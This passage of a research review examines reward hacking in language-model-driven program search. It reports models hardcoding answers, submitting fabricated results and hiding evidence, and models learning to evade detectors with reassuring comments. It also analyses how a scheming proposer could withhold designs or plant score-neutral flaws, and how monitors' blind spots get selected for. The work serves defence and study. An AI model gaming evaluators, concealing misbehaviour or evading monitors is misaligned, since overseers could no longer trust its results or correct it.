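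GPT-5's exploit rate also varies by task. Gabor and colleagues compare its 44% rate on their faulty problems with about 0% on ImpossibleBench, where passing the tests requires wrong answers. They suggest that models are more willing to hardcode one of several correct answers than a wrong one. On METR's longer tasks, GPT-5 exploited the evaluator in 18 of 789 attempts (2.3%), compared with 0.7% on the sound problems in *EvilGenie*.

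The detectors also have different thresholds. CAISI reported a case if its reviewing models gave it an average confidence of at least 5 out of 10. METR adds that the wording of a task can change how often a model cheats. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) avoid comparing numbers across papers when differences in method change what the numbers mean.

None of these rates can substitute for the probability p that one candidate in an evolutionary search contains an exploit. An agent's attempt may include dozens of actions and several test runs, while a proposer may write one reply and never see the evaluator's code. The studies show that models can produce exploits without an archive or parents, and that the frequency varies greatly with training and task.

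### Three routes to an exploit

An exploit can start as an accident, when an ordinary edit happens to score higher than it should and selection keeps it. It can be a shortcut that the model recognizes and deliberately proposes. It can also be an honest attempt at the task, as the model understood it, that the evaluator misjudged.

The server attack shows how hard it can be to tell a shortcut from a misjudged attempt. GPT-4o was asked to make the server stop responding, and it did. CAISI later acknowledged that its instructions hadn't said the model must use the specified weakness. It still counts the case as cheating, because its definition depends on what the evaluator intended and not on what the model understood. That definition is sensible for deciding whether a score is valid, but a count based on it doesn't separate shortcuts from misjudged attempts. The cache policy that rewrote locked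 code is similarly unclear, because the default prompt Poudel and colleagues describe never mentioned the markers around the code the model was allowed to change.

Each route should leave somewhat different signs.

| Sign | Accident | Recognized shortcut | Misjudged attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated reasoning | Describes an ordinary improvement | Often mentions the checker or the shortcut | Describes the task as the model read it |
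| Code comments | Describe ordinary code | May mention tests or known answers | May explain an assumption |
| First drafts, written without a parent | Rarely contain it | Contain it if the prompt reveals the gap | Often contain it if the wording is misleading |
| Effect of stating the rule clearly | Little or none | Uncertain | Should mostly disappear |

When a model's stated reasoning mentions a gap in the checking script, that is good evidence that the model noticed it. In one of Thaman's tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a classifier and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, worked out that the script never loaded the classifier, and submitted made-up results with an empty file. Its reasoning described this as prioritizing a valid submission when time was short, and didn't call it cheating.

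A missing rationale is much weaker evidence of whether an exploit was accidental than a stated one. In Thaman's tests, 72% of exploits by models that show their reasoning came with an explicit rationale. Suppose half the exploits in a log are accidents, which never have such a rationale, and the rest are recognized shortcuts, which have one 72% of the time. An exploit without a rationale then has a 22% chance of being a recognized shortcut. AISI found that models often didn't mention a cheating action in their reasoning. When AISI asked them afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

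Comments are useful because they stay in the archive after the reasoning is gone. But the loop copies them along with the code, so a comment may describe a decision from many generations earlier, and an auditor has to find the candidate where it first appeared. Comments can also make legitimate code look like an exploit. One program in *EvilGenie* compared its results with known test values, and its comments discussed what the test cases seemed to require. GPT-5 flagged it as an exploit, but the human reviewers cleared it because it calculated each answer properly and used the known values only to print the number of decimals the tests required.

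What a program does is usually more informative than its comments. The call-stack program that Sakarvadia and colleagues found on Cloudcast searched for the evaluator's own functions, which would be strong evidence that the model had recognized a shortcut even if the code had no comments.

If an exploit appears in first drafts, which are programs written from the task description alone, the model can produce it without a parent program or selection. Its appearance doesn't show whether the model found a gap in the evaluator or misread the task. The absence of an exploit is harder to interpret, because a rare one can be missed by chance. If an exploit arises about once in 8,000 candidates, as the one on transaction scheduling may have, an auditor needs about 24,000 first drafts for a 95% chance of seeing it, three times as many as Oved and colleagues drew. The prompts for first drafts also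 need to contain the same information about the evaluator as the loop's prompts, since a model can't recognize a gap in an evaluator it has never seen.

The most direct test is to state the missing rule and run the task again. CAISI rewrote its instructions to say that a generic attack on the server would count as a failure. It reports that clearer prompts reduced false alarms from its reviewing models, but this result doesn't measure how many exploits the new wording prevented.

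### A proposer with aims of its own

In the cases so far, any planning by the model served the task or the score. A proposer's planning could in principle serve another aim, such as leaving a security hole in the code it writes or making a line of research look unpromising. The loop selects only from the candidates it receives, so the proposer could influence the result through what it submits and withholds. It couldn't keep a low-scoring candidate in the search, because the loop discards those.

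A similar idea in research on model training is the *gradient hacker*, a hypothetical part of a neural network that steers the changes training makes to the network. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) reports failed attempts to build simple examples by hand, but says the failures may only reflect a lack of creativity. One obstacle is that training can change the weights that make up the hacker. A proposer in program search doesn't face this obstacle because the loop never changes the proposer's weights.

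*Exploration hacking* is a closer comparison. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) defines it as a model strategically changing what it tries during reinforcement learning to influence the outcome. The model might avoid everything that earns a high reward, so that training seems to have failed, or it might improve enough to look normal while steering toward a worse strategy. A proposer that held back its best ideas would influence an archive in much the same way.

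Such a proposer could be a worse adversary than selection alone, which favors only higher scores. Selection keeps pushing an exploit to its extreme, which often makes it easy to notice, as the fivefold score on transaction scheduling did. A proposer could make its exploit last by choosing one that adds a believable 2% to the score. It could also put the same flaw in every candidate. Selection wouldn't remove a flaw that doesn't affect the score, and it couldn't remove even one that lowers the score a little, because there would be no candidate without it.

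The case against a proposer hiding better designs is that it would have to be extremely consistent. Suppose an honest model would write a certain better design in one reply out of ten, and a model hiding that design would let it through on one in a thousand of those occasions. Over 8,000 replies, the design has a 55% chance of appearing at least once, and selection will then tend to spread it. Adding a second, honest model makes hiding even harder. If the honest model writes a tenth of the replies and includes the design in only 1% of them, the chance that the design appears at least once is over 99.9%. The proposer also has to predict scores correctly, or its own candidates will lose.

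This objection works against hidden designs and flaws that lower the score. It does little against flaws that don't affect the score, because the second model's clean candidates would have no advantage. The danger therefore depends mostly on how much the evaluator leaves out. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, an essay on using AI for safety research, treats tasks where the goal is to raise a number as easier to evaluate than research that people can judge only by thinking about it. Program search tasks have such a number, but it can leave out a great deal about a program several hundred lines long.

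No evolutionary run reported so far has shown a proposer pursuing an aim of its own. The call-stack program was an attempt to get a higher score. *Evo-Bench* (2026), which has language models repeatedly improve the software around an AI agent, checked the full record of every run for leaked answers and attempts to hide evidence. The audit led to zero scores for some trials and a corrected result for one model, MiniMax M3. But even if a model hid evidence, it may have done so only to get a higher score.

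The nearest evidence comes from outside evolutionary search. METR says that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and that OpenAI reported attempts by the model to get another instance of itself to hide evidence. Such coordination would help a proposer whose calls share no memory, but these reports don't show that the model would withhold good programs from a search.

The lack of cases is only weak reassurance, because a log contains only the candidates a proposer submitted, not those it could have written. In the AlphaEvolve work on Nikodym sets, the model produced much better constructions as soon as the researchers added a hint to the prompt. It had presumably not come up with them before, but a model that was withholding them could have produced the same log.

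## Trials of ways to catch or prevent exploits

Although a proposer may withhold information, most known exploits were logged, and a stricter check could have caught them. Such a check can run at three points. As part of the evaluator, it denies the exploit a high score. As a filter on parents, it leaves the score unchanged but stops the exploit from producing descendants. After the search, it can examine just the winning program. A check that works well at one point may work badly at another, because the search favours programs that get past any check that affects selection.

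### Stricter evaluators

Exact checks work best when their author can write the whole task as a condition, as Georgiev and colleagues did when they replaced rounded arithmetic with exact fractions. Formal verification goes further, because a proof assistant such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if a small core program, the kernel, confirms every step. Repeated attempts can't defeat a correct check of this kind, but a search can still find solutions that violate a condition the check's author left out. For example, a formally verified test that a list is in order would still accept GenProg's empty list. The software that runs the check also needs protection. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, reports that a benchmark accepted a Lean proof after the submission had disabled the kernel's type check.

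A coverage requirement makes a candidate do every part of the task, for instance by rejecting any schedule that omits a transaction. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, warns that if breaking a rule only subtracts a penalty, the search may find candidates that still score higher by breaking it. The guide recommends a much heavier penalty. Rejecting the candidate outright is safer, since no gain elsewhere can then make up for the violation.

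A search may also delete the part of a program that reveals its failures. In a case study from *Barbarians at the Gate*, OpenEvolve modified a team of language-model agents that write software. The score fell with each failure in the team's work, including failures of verification. When the researchers let the search change which agents were on the team, it removed the one that verified the work. The resulting team succeeded on 30% of a set of programming tasks, compared with 40% for the starting version and 53% for the best earlier version.

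*Barbarians at the Gate* recommends limiting which code the search can change, scoring several properties at once, adding adversarial tests and using varied workloads. This advice comes from case studies, not from a test of how much each measure reduces exploits.

An author can test an evaluator before the search by giving it answers known to be wrong. Rajan made 780 spoiled versions of correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks, for example by scaling the numbers or shuffling the rows. On 35 tasks, the evaluator accepted no clearly wrong output. On one of the other five, it gave full marks to a table whose key entries weren't numbers. Language models told to attack these tasks had exploited none of the five gaps. To test a circle-packing evaluator this way, an author would delete a circle or enlarge a radius in a valid packing and confirm that the score drops to zero.

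### Locked code, hidden scoring and held-out data

Written rules protect code only if software enforces them. Poudel and colleagues write in an appendix that their evaluator rejected any cache policy that returned the wrong number of positions, yet the exploit in their longest run returned the wrong number and still won. They later drafted a version that also blocks edits outside the marked region, but they didn't use it for any of their reported results.

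Google Cloud advises comparing the locked code with the original after every edit and rejecting programs that use certain system functions, including Python's tools for inspecting running code. The second check would probably have stopped the Cloudcast program that searched the call stack. *Evo-Bench* keeps its scoring software where the model can't modify it. These measures limit what selection can reward, whether the proposer planned the exploit or found it by chance.

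Hiding the scoring code, which Google Cloud recommends, can keep a model from learning of a gap and planning to exploit it. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 5.5 attack two recent sets of terminal tasks, 129 in all, both with and without access to the tests. It exploited three tasks, and only after reading the tests. But hiding the code doesn't stop selection from finding a gap by chance. AlphaEvolve exploited the triangle problem when its prompt asked only for lists of numbers. Hiding the code also withholds information that the model could use legitimately. Telling the model not to break the rules doesn't stop selection from finding a gap by chance either.

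Google Cloud also recommends fixed random seeds, which give the same program the same score every time but make the test predictable. In data used to train a coding model, Rajan found a program that recognized the test's seeds and returned answers from a stored table. A final check with new seeds would expose that program.

Held-out data, meaning test cases that play no part in the search, can catch programs that work only on the visible cases, but not exploits that work on any data, such as the false prices on Cloudcast. It also becomes a weaker check with repeated use. If a researcher runs ten searches and keeps the one with the best held-out score, the held-out cases have become part of selection.

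### Why a repair has to be run

A language model can quickly write a new test to block an exploit, but the test may also reject correct code. Rajan measured how well such tests work on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests and an accepted fix for each. Claude Sonnet 4 tried to write patches that passed the tests without properly fixing the bug, and succeeded on 11 of 49 tasks. The same model then wrote tests to block the exploits on tasks that Rajan had selected for repair. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result on the accepted fix, 65 (61.9%) rejected that fix.

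Rajan examined six faulty tests from another run and found an ordinary bug in each. One checked for decoded special characters in the output of a function that encodes them. Another passed the same argument twice and crashed.

In a search, a test added to close a gap can do more harm than the gap itself if it rejects correct programs. Only wrong programs can then pass, so the search selects only those. The proposer may also respond to a faulty test. In *EvilGenie*, Codex hardcoded answers far more often on the problems with faulty tests.

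A new test needs to be run on the exploit as well as on a correct program, because it may accept both. Rajan also had a language model judge whether each test would block its exploit. In the run that didn't first try the tests on the accepted fix, the judge reported that seven of eight exploitable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. In the runs that did try the tests on the fix first, the judge was still wrong in 16 of the 42 cases that execution could settle, because the test also accepted the exploit.

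A repair therefore has to accept a correct program and reject the exploit, and running it on both shows whether it does. When Rajan applied both conditions to a larger set of wrong fixes from training data, 290 of 324 got a working test. The 61.9% failure rate comes from a small experiment with an older model, so newer models may write better tests. Open-ended searches also lack a known correct answer to test against. The test's author can use the starting program and the best human solutions, but a new test might still reject a correct program of an unfamiliar kind.

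Better models also find more gaps. On the same 49 tasks with the same tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found exploits on an average of 57.8%, compared with 22.4% for Sonnet 4. Both models had part of the accepted fix. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 found exploits on 32%. Even extensive repairs leave gaps. According to Rajan, the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, but Sonnet 5.5 still exploited 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

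*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) automates the process by using one agent to attack an evaluator and another to repair it. Rajan cites a similar system by Zeng, Zhong and colleagues that cut Claude Opus 5's success rate in attacking a set of terminal tasks from 69.9% to 12.1%. That is a large improvement, but a search that makes thousands of attempts would test the remaining gaps far more heavily. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) argues that each fix tends to lead to new exploits in whatever the evaluator still doesn't measure.

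### Barring exploits from becoming parents

In Vesper, the system built by Ishibashi and colleagues, a second agent reads each candidate after scoring and flags exploits. Flagged programs can't become parents. This affects only selection, so the proposer can still write the same exploit again.

The table shows each condition's best valid result from two circle-packing runs. In some conditions, the proposer could also consult a database of past attempts.

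| Proposer | Database | Best without detector | Best with detector | Candidates without | Candidates with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | No | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 452 | 338 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | Yes | 2.63599 | 2.63110 | 742 | 568 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex mini | No | 2.63586 | 2.62721 | 110 | 101 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex mini | Yes | 2.63598 | 2.61232 | 90 | 87 |

Ishibashi and colleagues write that the detector improved the results for GPT-5.2 Codex, but their figures show a tie in one condition and a lower score in the other. Every condition had the same token budget, but with the larger model, the runs that used the detector produced about a quarter fewer candidates. Each condition had only two runs, so the small differences in score may be due to chance. The researchers give no error rate for the detector, so readers can't tell how many legitimate programs it blocked or how many exploits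 it missed.

To find the best valid result without the detector, they discarded scores above 3. This was safe for this problem because the circles can't cover more area than the square, which limits the sum of the 26 radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. Few engineering tasks have such a limit, so a detector might be more useful in engineering.

A filter can also act before the evaluator runs. In *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which combines program search with reinforcement learning, a language model first reads each program. Programs it flags are not run and get a reward of −0.5, and only programs with a positive reward can become parents for further improvement. This saves compute, but the model has to judge each program from its code alone.

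### What model judges miss

A filter of this kind depends on how well a model can recognize an exploit. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this with TRACE, a set of 517 transcripts of coding sessions, 249 of which contain no exploit. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the transcripts and people checked them. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a detection rate of 45% when it read transcripts one at a time and 63% when it compared several.

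The detection rate is a macro F1 score, which combines missed exploits and false alarms into one number, so these percentages are not the share of exploits the judge caught. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, never raised a false alarm on single transcripts but missed a large share of the exploits.

The judges were better at recognizing mechanical exploits, such as altered tests, than ones that depended on context, such as leaked information or misused tools. They also tended to excuse an exploit if the user in the transcript had accepted the result or the agent had been open about its shortcut. A filter that relies on such judges might therefore miss an exploit if a comment beside it admits the shortcut.

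Comparing transcripts worked best when most of those in a group were honest. A judge that compares programs from an archive would lose this advantage as an exploit spread through the archive. Adding a second judge may not help much either, because three of the best models, from different developers, gave the same verdict about 91% of the time. At these detection rates, that much agreement means they shared many of their mistakes.

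The transcripts are synthetic and the judges date from January 2026, so the exact rates may not apply to current models reading evolved programs.

### Selection favours what the detector misses

Suppose an archive of 200 programs contains 20 exploits. Nineteen print stored answers, and the twentieth hides its stored answers in a table that looks like ordinary settings. A detector that always catches the first kind and always misses the second would catch 95% of the exploits in this archive.

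The loop removes the 19 detected exploits, which leaves one exploit and 180 honest programs. If that exploit has the same threefold advantage as in the earlier calculation, the ratio of exploits to honest programs starts at 1 to 180 and triples each round. After five rounds, exploits make up 57% of the archive, and the detector catches none of them.

Without the filter, exploits would have made up 96% of the archive by then, so the filter slowed their spread. But about 95% of those exploits would have been the obvious kind. If all exploits score equally well, running the same detector only on the final winner would have a 95% chance of exposing a winning exploit. Filtering removes that chance, because the only exploits left are ones the detector misses.

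If the detector instead made its mistakes at random, each child of an exploit would have a separate 5% chance of passing inspection. For every child that a program without the exploit left in the archive, an exploiting program would leave only 3 × 0.05 = 0.15, and the exploit would die out. Real judges' mistakes are unlikely to be random in this way, because a child's code closely resembles its parent's. In TRACE, repeated runs of the same judge agreed about 90% of the time on identical transcripts.

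*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports the same contrast in reinforcement learning. A model penalized for exploits that a detector caught learned to use the detector's consistent blind spots. Simulated detectors with similar accuracy but random mistakes worked as well or better. The model also learned to surround its exploits with reassuring explanations and printed test results. This is only indirect evidence about program search, but an archive could preserve such explanations if comments are copied from parent programs to their children.

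If the proposer is shown which programs the detector flagged, or why, it can infer what triggers the detector and write exploits that avoid it. This can produce undetected exploits faster than selection alone. Withholding the verdicts removes that information, but selection still favours exploits that the detector misses.

### Checking only the winners

If a detector examines only the final programs, its blind spots can't influence the search. For 40 seed runs of 200 candidates, the costs compare as follows, assuming that a careful human check takes half an hour:

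| | Filter during the search | Audit of the winners |
|---|---|---|
| Programs to check | 8,000 | 40 |
| Time for a person to check them all | 4,000 hours | 20 hours |
| When the check catches an exploit | The search continues from other parents | The run may have nothing honest to offer |
| When the check misses an exploit | The exploit can spread | The false result stands |
| When the check rejects an honest program | A promising line may end unnoticed | A person can review the decision |

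An audit can check programs more thoroughly, but it may come too late to save the run. Oved and colleagues had to drop three seed runs on transaction scheduling because every program near the top used the exploit. Poudel and colleagues still had an exploit-free program in their records, from iteration 1,073 of a 1,500-iteration run that had taken about three weeks. The last 427 iterations, over a quarter of the total, contributed nothing to the policy they reported. An audit doesn't reduce either planning or selection pressure during the search, so the same exploit can return in the next run. Removing exploit text from a finished prompt has the same limitation.

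Repeated use also makes an audit more likely to let an exploit through. Suppose the top 20 programs all contain different exploits, and the auditor has an independent 5% chance of missing each one. An auditor who works down the list until a program passes has a 64% chance of accepting an exploit. A researcher who reruns a search until its best program passes takes a similar risk.

A search can use both methods if they rely on different checks. Exact tests of coverage and validity belong in the evaluator, where they stop known exploits before they spread. A model judge, fresh test cases or a human reader can then check the winners, as long as the search has had no chance to adapt to them. The loop could also record a judge's verdicts without using them to choose parents. A sudden rise in flagged programs would be a reason to stop the run and repair the evaluator, although each repair and restart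 would let the judge's verdicts influence the search slightly.
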